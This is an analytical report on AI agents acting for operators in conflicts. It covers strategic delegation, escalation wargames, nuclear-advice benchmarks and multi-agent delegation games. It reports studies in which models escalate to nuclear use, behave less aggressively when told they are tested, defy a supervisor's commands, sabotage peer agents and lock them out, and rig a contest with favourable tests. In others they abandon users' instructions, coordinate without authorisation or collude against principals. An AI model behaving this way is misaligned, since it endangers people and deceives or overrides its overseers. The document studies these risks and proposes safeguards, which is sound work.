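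If agents could reliably read one another's instructions, owners could use them to escape the bad outcome in the duopoly. Ao and Wu recount that Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 how publicly visible contracts can support cooperation, and that Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that inspect each other can do the same. Suppose each owner orders an agent to make 7.5 units if the other agent has the same order, and 10 otherwise. If both do, the price is 15 above cost and each owner earns 112.5. An owner who gives a different order faces a rival making 10 units and can earn at most 100. This arrangement would look like a cartel if the owners were companies, and more like arms control if they were navies.

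### Biased leaders and war

A country that bargains through its leader is also a principal with an agent. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, ask what kind of leader its citizens should want. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1 and weighs war as the country as a whole would. A leader who would win glory from a victory, or who would send other people's children to fight, has a higher ratio. (This is a ratio, unlike the bias in the models of reporting and delegation, which was a distance.)

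In their worked example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country that goes to war can expect to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so it is 10 worse off on average. A leader with bias B sees the prospect as

20B − 30,

and prefers war to peace without payment if B is above 1.5.

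The other country can buy such a leader off with money, territory or some other concession. A payment of t is worth B × t to the leader, so the smallest payment that prevents war is

t = 20 − 30/B.

A leader with a bias of 2.5 would accept 8. Since war would cost the other country 10 on average, its unbiased leader will pay the 8.

| Leaders | First country's wealth | Second country's wealth |
|---|---|---|
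| Both unbiased | 100 | 100 |
| First has a bias of 2.5, second unbiased | 108 | 92 |
| Both have a bias of 2.5 | 90 on average, after a war | 90 on average, after a war |

Citizens who don't want war can therefore gain from a leader who does, but only through the payment their country receives to keep the peace. The argument for a biased leader would be much weaker if countries could not make such payments, or could not trust each other to keep the peace after receiving one. Jackson and Morelli show that without payments, citizens do best with a leader who shares their view of war.

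In the duopoly, an owner facing an aggressive manager should hire one too, since 72 is better than 64, but in the table a country facing a biased leader should choose an unbiased one, since 92 is better than 90. If one country chooses first and publicly, the result is one biased leader, one unbiased leader and no war. If they choose at the same time, each may appoint a biased leader in the hope that the other will not.

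War can also follow when the countries choose leaders in turn without knowing how much will be at stake. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner will take either 40 or 60, but nobody knows which when the first country picks its leader. A leader with a bias of 3 will demand 10 if the prize is 40, which the other country will just barely accept, and about 17 if it is 60, which the other country will refuse. A leader with a bias of 2 will demand 5 or 10, and neither demand will lead to war. If the smaller prize is 90% likely, the first country can expect to end up with 108 under the more biased leader and 105.5 under the other, so it does better to choose the more biased leader, despite a 10% chance of a war that its own citizens do not want.

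*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extends the model to leaders who stay in office for a long time. In this version, a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

An operator could probably set an AI negotiator's bias more precisely than voters can choose a president's. The danger in the second example would remain, because it comes from ignorance of the stakes, not from imprecision in choosing the leader. Finer control might even increase the danger by encouraging operators to set the bias just below the level at which they think war would start.

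### How people respond to delegates

There is more theory than evidence about whether AI agents work as commitments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative. It also cites experiments with repeated games in which each person was tempted to let others do the cooperating. A few players who cooperated regardless of what others did could sustain cooperation among more selfish players. This fits the idea that fixed conduct influences an opponent, although those players were not acting on anyone's behalf.

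Other experiments suggest that delegation changes what people ask for. According to Ao and Wu, Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or some training examples than when they had to dictate each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions. An operator might therefore end up with an aggressive agent without having considered its effect on the opponent, because it is easier to tell an agent to win than to tell it to deceive someone.

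### Nuclear threats that carry themselves out

The most direct evidence comes from nuclear deterrence, which is also the most extreme case. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically does not account for that danger unless somebody has programmed it to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

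Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a vague warning and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the explicit threat, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch if it detected a NATO attack.

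In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. Those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would launch a nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automation group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% in the other group. Participants also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely with automation.

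That experiment used a strongly worded statement that a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed the statement and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment used the softer wording with 117 members of the UK Parliament, each of whom read both explicit threats. On average, they estimated a 39% chance of a nuclear strike in both cases, so automation did not make the threat more believable. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could reason with, or may have thought that backing down from an automated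 threat would be easier to explain to voters.

The results from Parliament are the most relevant to real decisions, and they do not support the simplest version of Schelling's argument. If automation worked by making the threat more certain, the politicians' estimates should have risen, and they did not. Automation may still have influenced the politicians, but the sample was small and the mechanism is unclear.

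All three experiments also left out the problem of visibility. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to find that out for itself and judge whether Putin could secretly switch the system off again.

Explicit threats had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation makes a threat more convincing by taking the decision away from people, but this also removes the person who might catch a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American attack was a computer error, and did not pass it on.

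### Judging a deliberately disloyal agent

Strategic delegation makes it harder to say what a loyal agent is. Suppose an auditor visits the first firm in the duopoly after it alone has hired a manager. The rival is making 7.5 units, and the manager is making 15 when 11.25 would earn the owner more. Judged by that decision alone, the manager is costing the owner about 14. But the rival is making so little because it knows the manager cares about something other than profit. If the owner openly replaced the manager with someone who cared only about profit, the rival would go back to 10 units and the owner's earnings would fall from 112.5 to 100.

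An operator could use the same argument to excuse an agent that is out of control. A commander whose vessel keeps charging at fishing boats might say that its aggression deters the other navy. The claim is credible only if the commander chose that disposition before the trouble began, the other navy knew about it, and there is evidence that the other navy sent fewer boats as a result. An agent that escalates unexpectedly meets none of these conditions, and its operator suffers the consequences of its aggression without influencing the opponent.

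Even a well-chosen agent can leave everybody worse off, as when both owners earn 72. An agreement to give up such agents could restore the 100, and the theory suggests it might hold. Cheating on an arms agreement usually brings the most gain when it is secret, but a secretly aggressive manager earns the owner only 86. To gain anything, the cheating side has to reveal its aggressive agent, and the other side can then respond in kind. This protection fails if one side can reveal its agent too late for the other to respond, or if aggressive agents are useful for some reason besides their effect on the opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz propose international limits on automation in nuclear command. They list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having already made policy commitments of this kind, but not Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal.

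## Escalation

Escalation is a move to a more intense or dangerous level of conflict. Some operators want it, and some choose an aggressive agent to influence an opponent. It becomes an agency problem when an agent escalates further than its operator would have chosen.

Escalation can happen in four ways. The agent's objective may leave out part of what the operator stands to lose. The agent may misread the opponent. The opponent may mistake the agent's error for something the operator ordered. Machines on both sides may also react to each other faster than people can intervene. These problems need different remedies, since correcting the agent's objective won't make it better at reading the opponent, and neither change will help if the opponent misunderstands what the agent did.

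### Gambling for resurrection

A head of state usually knows more than the public about a foreign war. Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed this as a principal-agent problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens who can't see what their leader knew have to judge by results. A leader who expects to lose office over a defeat then has a reason to fight on against bad odds, because victory would save the leader's career and even a limited defeat would end it as surely as a catastrophe.

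The same thing could happen in the strait. Suppose the patrol vessel is chasing a raider that is about to reach its own waters. Letting it go costs the operator 10. Following it across the line gives a 20% chance of a capture worth 20, and otherwise leads to a clash that costs 50. On average the pursuit is worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 50 = −36,

so the operator would rather let the raider go. The agent's choice depends on what its score counts.

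| What the agent's score counts | Letting the raider go | Pursuing it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the operator's gains and losses | −10 | −36 | Let it go |
| The same, but no loss counts for more than 10 | −10 | −4 | Pursue |
| One point for a capture, nothing otherwise | 0 | 0.2 | Pursue |

An agent that scores points only for captures will pursue whenever it has any chance of success, but its operator would want it to pursue only if that chance were above 57%. A leader who can lose office only once resembles the agent whose losses are capped at 10.

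The operator can remove the temptation by penalizing disasters more heavily. In this example, the agent lets the raider go once its penalty for a clash exceeds 17.5. The operator can also penalize small defeats less. If the penalty for letting the raider go were only 3, the agent would prefer that to a pursuit worth −4. With human leaders, though, leniency also weakens their reason to avoid defeat.

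An AI agent has no office to lose, which is an advantage because it has a reason to gamble only if its training or task gives it an objective that treats all losses as equally bad. A developer could create such an objective by accident, for example by rewarding an agent for each simulated battle it wins and scoring every loss as zero, however severe.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Payne, who had AI models play out 21 nuclear crises over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Deadlines reversed the models' ranking by wins against each other.

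| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

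Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. The scoring may also have contributed, because a narrow defeat counted the same as ruin, much as it does for a leader about to lose office. Territory also generally went to whichever side had acted more intensely that turn, so late escalation was often worth the risk. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of the accompanying stories. In one, players read that their regime might fall and that "all options must be considered".

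Some evidence suggests that newer models also give more weight to victory than to its costs. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high. Of these five factors, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. On average, its effect was about four times that of economic cost. But "high" and "low" are vague, so these weights could suit some operators and not others.

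### Misreading the opponent

An agent that shares all its operator's aims will still escalate if it expects an attack that isn't coming. Payne had each model forecast its opponent's next move. He measured the errors by assigning each option a number, up to 1,000, that the models did not see. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On average, Gemini overestimated its opponent's aggression by 55 points, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43.

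In one scenario, players were told that their opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini interpreted its opponent's repeated warnings as cover for final preparations and launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4, the only such attack that any model chose. In another game with the same scenario, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its opponent, Gemini, de-escalated in response, but Claude later increased the pressure and won.

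Small misreadings can also compound. If two agents each try to match the other's last move but perceive it as 10% stronger than it was, the exchange will be almost ten times as intense after 24 moves as at the start, although neither agent tried to exceed the other's move. If each perceived the other's moves as 10% weaker, the exchange would fade to about 8% of its original intensity.

Underestimating an opponent is also risky, because the opponent may take advantage. GPT-5.2's rivals learned that it would hold back, and it lost every open-ended game against them. Even an agent with a good forecasting record can misjudge an opponent whose situation changes. Claude's forecasts showed almost no bias toward overestimating or underestimating its opponents, yet near the end of one 12-turn game, when it was far ahead, it took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness and lost to a sudden threat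 of strategic nuclear attack.

### Accidents that look like orders

Payne also built accidents into the games. Any action at or above the level of a nuclear warning had a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning in one case and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other. Payne states in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not. Its choices were still very dangerous. The final warning was one step below all-out war, so any accident would lead there, and the chance of an accident was at least 5%. An operator should therefore judge an agent's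 action partly by what would happen if it went slightly wrong.

A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complains that press coverage made the models look bloodthirsty. The ratio in its title is correct but based on only three events. The 95% figure often repeated in the press refers to two different results in Payne's study. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure in its headline for warnings and threats, but also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use.

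No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, though each was prompted to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents had some reason to be suspicious, because the models often deliberately did more than they had announced. An admission would also have proved little, since a player who had attacked on purpose could have made the same claim.

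An operator can make this problem worse by exaggerating how reliable its agent is. Suppose headquarters would order the patrol vessel across the line on 1% of nights, and the agent crosses by mistake on another 4%. When the vessel crosses, there is an 80% chance it was a mistake. But if the operator has convinced the other navy that the agent makes this mistake on only 0.25% of nights, that navy will put the chance of a mistake at 20%.

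Real accidents would often be harder to explain than Payne's, because his players knew at once that something had gone wrong. In the strait, the commander may not know why the vessel moved until someone has examined the sensor log. Showing the log to the other navy might convince it that the crossing was a mistake, but would also reveal how to cause another crossing.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

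On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down more than 9% at its lowest point. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* uses this "flash crash" as a warning about military AI. A large sale of futures contracts set off high-frequency trading programs, which traded rapidly among themselves as prices fell. Human investors then sold too, which made the fall worse. Selling made sense for each of them but harmed them all. The exact cause is still disputed.

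The article argues that military AI systems could set off a "flash war" in a similar way, even with people formally in charge. Officers who have only minutes to respond to a reported invasion would probably follow the machine's advice. In the example of two agents that overestimate each other's moves by 10%, a tenfold escalation takes 24 days at one move a day but 24 seconds at one move a second.

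But most military action is much slower than trading. Programs attacking and defending a computer network can respond to each other in a fraction of a second, but a missile takes minutes to arrive and a patrol vessel may need hours to reach its target. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyber operations, electronic warfare and air defence. Fast systems could also start a slower war by sending a stream of alarming reports to people who control other weapons.

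Markets also recover more easily. Share prices rose again within minutes, and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but the sinking of a ship is irreversible.

The most important difference is that a stock exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, while no such authority can halt two opposing navies. During the crash, an automatic five-second pause stopped trading in the futures contract at the centre of the fall, and its price then began to recover. Exchanges already had "circuit breakers" that could halt the whole market during a crash, and regulators afterwards introduced them for individual shares.

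The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's article proposes a treaty requiring every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker that would pause or reduce attacks when a measure of escalation rose too quickly. The measure might include the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the types of weapon in use. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. An aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker, so the article suggests designing the measure to detect subtler attacks. A state that had just seized an island might also trigger the breaker on purpose, because a pause would give it time to dig in. Each side would also need proof that the other had not switched its breaker off.

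One side can slow an exchange without a treaty if each move is a reply to the last, because the exchange can go no faster than the slower side. Limiting the patrol agent to one escalatory step an hour would stretch the 24-move exchange to about 12 hours. The limit would not help against an opponent that attacked without waiting for a reply, so an operator might apply it to pursuits and warning shots but not to defence against incoming missiles.

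Payne's games do not test any of this, because the players moved in turns.

### How often models recommend nuclear force

The first well-known experiments on AI and escalation date from 2024 and used models that are long obsolete. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 each played eight countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all of the models escalated at first and that the timing followed no predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

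*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a state either to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

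The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% of escalation answers (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, and Claude never did. Even so, low rates can add up over a long crisis. If an agent had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use at each of 50 decisions, the chance that it would do so at least once would be

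1 − 0.981⁵⁰ ≈ 62%.

The real figure would be lower if most of these answers came from a few extreme scenarios.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from these prompts, so an official who asked it once might get a nuclear recommendation that it would not repeat. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to choose a nuclear option.

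On average, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

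An informal test of newer models found differences that are harder to explain by doctrine. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own side's civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. An operator would face a hidden type that appears only against certain opponents, and testing the agent against a fictional country could miss it.

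### What wargames show about delegation

These experiments are weaker evidence about agents acting for operators than their subject suggests. In Payne's games each model played a national leader, so it was the principal. It had no operator whose wishes it could ignore, and there was no agency cost to measure. The briefings also described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini described its own "unpredictable bravado", it was partly repeating its brief. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played.

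The games gave players little reason to make concessions. Players were told that backing down would bring further losses, and giving ground could only bring them closer to defeat. The models never chose anything less escalatory than returning forces to their starting positions, an option they picked 45 times, or in 7% of choices. People might have conceded anyway, out of fear of a real war, but no human players took part, so this is untested.

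In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, the model is an adviser, which is closer to real delegation. But Jensen and colleagues did not specify what the operator wanted and had no answers from human experts for comparison. A model that threatens nuclear force in a fifth of these scenarios might be more or less aggressive than its operator. The fixed options also left out steps such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time and often proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them.

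Disobedience is more directly relevant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which simulated agents sometimes launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. The 12 models tested, including o1 and Claude 3.5, are also now obsolete.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise an exercise. In half of his trials, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from 21 to 7 out of 100, and it fell for all 20 models. Their priorities changed mainly because they gave less weight to the chance of success and to domestic support. A model may therefore appear less aggressive in a wargame that looks like a safety test than it would be in use.

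A wargame that looks like fiction could have the opposite effect, because a model may treat it as a game to win. The result would still be relevant, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people in July 2026 while reasoning that they were simulated. It is not known which effect is stronger in any of these studies.

A better test of delegation would give the model an operator with stated losses, such as the 10 and 50 in the pursuit of the raider. Researchers could then change how they score the model while keeping the operator's losses the same, and count how often it gambles against the operator's interests. They could test for misreading separately by giving the model false sensor data, and compare its choices with those of officers given the same orders.

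### Could AI calm a crisis?

Elbaum and Panter argue that simple precautions can prevent much of the escalation seen in wargames. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. Asking the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

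The experiment shows that an operator's instructions can make a large difference. But it used one weak model and ten runs of each version, and even the calmer versions escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that gave away everything its operator cared about could have scored very well.

Other games have stopped short of war. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players represented two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised the researchers, who had expected more escalation based on earlier studies. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in one of Payne's open-ended games, neither went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. This restraint worked when both sides practised it but led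 to defeat against other models.

AI could also give commanders more time to think. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 trial, software drew up plans about 18 minutes faster than people did. A commander could use that time to check the plan or contact the other side, or could attack 18 minutes sooner. The trial did not test which option commanders would choose, but in a crisis, those who feared that the other side would act first would be more inclined to attack sooner.

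Replacing crews with machines may also reduce the pressure to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. That aircraft was remotely operated, but the same reasoning would apply if the other navy sank the patrol vessel in the strait, unless the vessel had first sunk a crewed fishing boat.

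## Many agents, many principals

Two uncrewed vessels may meet in the strait, each steered by an AI agent acting for a distant commander. The outcome for each commander depends on how well their own agent serves them and on how the two agents deal with each other. An operator running several agents has a similar problem even without an opponent, because the agents have to work together.

### Delegation games

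*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies cases in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. A delegation game consists of two games with the same moves, which only the agents make. The agents' game specifies how much each combination of moves is worth to each agent, and the principals' game specifies how much it is worth to each principal.

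A control problem arises when an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem arises when agents fail to work well together, which can happen even if each serves its principal faithfully. Either problem can come from differing preferences (a lack of alignment) or from a lack of capability.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. Congestion lowers each car's score by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront.

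| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they split up and took turns on the autobahn over many trips, each would average 4. Each car's best outcome is to have the autobahn to itself every time and score 6, but they can't both have that. The cars score 3 rather than 4 because they fail to cooperate, but no skill at cooperating could get both to 6, because their preferences conflict.

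These are the cars' payoffs, and the passengers' may differ. Suppose the first passenger values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the same loss from congestion. A car with those preferences would take the beachfront, and both passengers would get 6. If the car prefers the autobahn, its passenger gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other passenger gets 3. The first car's control problem therefore reduces its own passenger's payoff by 7 and the other passenger's by 3. A car that wanted the beachfront but took the autobahn because of a miscalculation would cause the same losses.

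Sourbut and colleagues measure each kind of failure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent secures, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best joint outcome |

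An agent that gets 8 from options worth between 0 and 10 has an individual capability of 0.8. Two cars that both take the autobahn each have perfect individual capability, because neither could do better by changing only its own route, but their collective capability is 0.

### Good agents and bad outcomes

Principals can end up with almost nothing even when they control their agents perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The version below has the same structure, with payoffs out of 100. Each agent has exactly its commander's preferences, so each payoff applies to both the agent and its commander.

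| | Second vessel holds back | Second vessel pushes forward |
|---|---|---|
| First vessel holds back | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| First vessel pushes forward | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pushing forward always earns one extra point, so two perfectly rational agents both do it. Each commander gets 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. If the advantage of pushing forward were only a tenth of a point, the loss would be 99.8%. More obedient agents wouldn't help, because each already does what its commander would do in its place.

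Agents with very similar preferences can fail just as badly. In another family of games in the paper, the agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of moves grows, yet the share of the payoff they lose approaches 100%.

Even agents that are perfect at both control and cooperation may disappoint one principal. Suppose one navy scores its agent out of 100 and the other scores its agent out of 10. Two agents that maximised the combined score would give up all 10 of the second navy's points to gain 11 for the first. Neither navy could then do better without the other doing worse, but the second commander would be unlikely to consider the result a success.

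Sourbut and colleagues tested their theory on randomly generated games, without AI models. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes.

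They then tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. To judge an agent's skill, an observer needs to know what better and worse play would have achieved, and watching agents of fixed ability may never reveal this. The observer also must see the agents act both alone and together. A commander can arrange that for friendly agents in an exercise, but not for the other navy's agents.

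### When the principals are opponents

The average payoff is a reasonable measure of success for two passengers, but less so for two navies. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, cooperation cannot help both, and an agent that helps its opponent betrays its commander. But most conflicts leave some room for common interests. Neither navy wants an accidental collision, and in the table above both commanders would want their agents to hold back.

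Agents can sometimes show restraint without exchanging messages, each holding back only as long as the other does. The closest evidence for this comes from commerce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without a direct channel they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

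This cooperation would benefit the sellers' owners and harm their customers. The pricing game is only weak evidence that two navies' agents would show restraint, because a price cut, unlike the loss of a ship, is easy to reverse. Opposing machines may also react to each other too fast for restraint to develop.

Anthropic links the result to how similarly its agents behaved, but similarity doesn't always help. Although its agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

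Agents can also bargain openly. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Most of the runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

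In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

Whether the agents betrayed their users depends on what those users wanted. A user who mainly needed a working program may have been glad that the fighting stopped, while one who needed a particular language lost a contest they had never agreed to. In many of the successful truces, the agents asked a human to intervene, which is safer for the principals. Two navies have no common superior to ask, so each commander would have to decide beforehand which concessions an agent may make.

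A bargain can also help an agent's future principals while harming its present one. Suppose the two cars agree to take turns giving way on the autobahn. The car that gives way today scores 2 instead of 3, and tomorrow it scores 6 instead of 3. A passenger who rides in it both days gains 2 overall, but if today's passenger never returns, that person loses 1 and tomorrow's passenger gains 3.

### Collusion against the principals

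In collusion against the principals, agents cooperate at their principals' expense. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 using a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor may find evidence about the agent that the principal cannot see. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to do so.

Suppose evidence of careless work would cost the agent 30. The agent will pay the supervisor up to 30 to suppress it. If concealing a bribe wastes a third of its value, the supervisor receives at most 20, so the principal must offer the supervisor more than 20 for the evidence. The threat of collusion therefore adds to the agency cost even if nobody pays a bribe.

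A supervisor who controls rewards can also do harm by overpaying agents in return for kickbacks, as *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* describes. Promises of reward can be more believable when the principal delegates pay to a supervisor who cares less about the cost, but a supervisor who cares too little will give money away. An AI supervisor that hands out computing time may not care at all what it costs unless its designers give it a reason to.

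Asseyer, who also models collusion, finds that the principal should communicate directly with both the supervisor and the agent if the supervisor's budget is small enough and the work is valuable. An AI supervisor usually has no money, so this result supports giving the operator direct access to reports from the agents being supervised.

AI agents may not need bribes to cooperate against instructions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's tests communicated and coordinated without authorisation that year.

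Collusion with an opponent's agent can be hard to tell from useful restraint. Suppose both navies score their agents by the number of nights without an incident. The two agents might learn to stay out of a channel that smugglers use and report quiet nights, just as they would if they were holding back to avoid a war. Useful restraint differs from collusion in that the commanders would approve of it if they knew the facts. Message logs would not reveal the collusion if the agents arrived at it without communicating. A commander could instead run the agent in an exercise against a vessel that always holds back, and check whether the agent still patrols the channel.

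### Chains of delegation

Under a single operator, agents often pass work to other agents. A commander might instruct an agent that directs a fleet, which instructs one that directs a group of vessels, which instructs the agent on each vessel. Suppose the order is to follow suspicious boats but stay out of the other navy's waters unless lives are in danger. If each of the three handovers preserves the exception 90% of the time, it reaches the vessel with probability

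0.9³ ≈ 73%.

If a report of equal complexity returns through the same three links, both messages arrive intact 53% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. Copies of one model may tend to drop the same kind of condition, so most orders could arrive intact while orders containing that kind of condition almost always failed.

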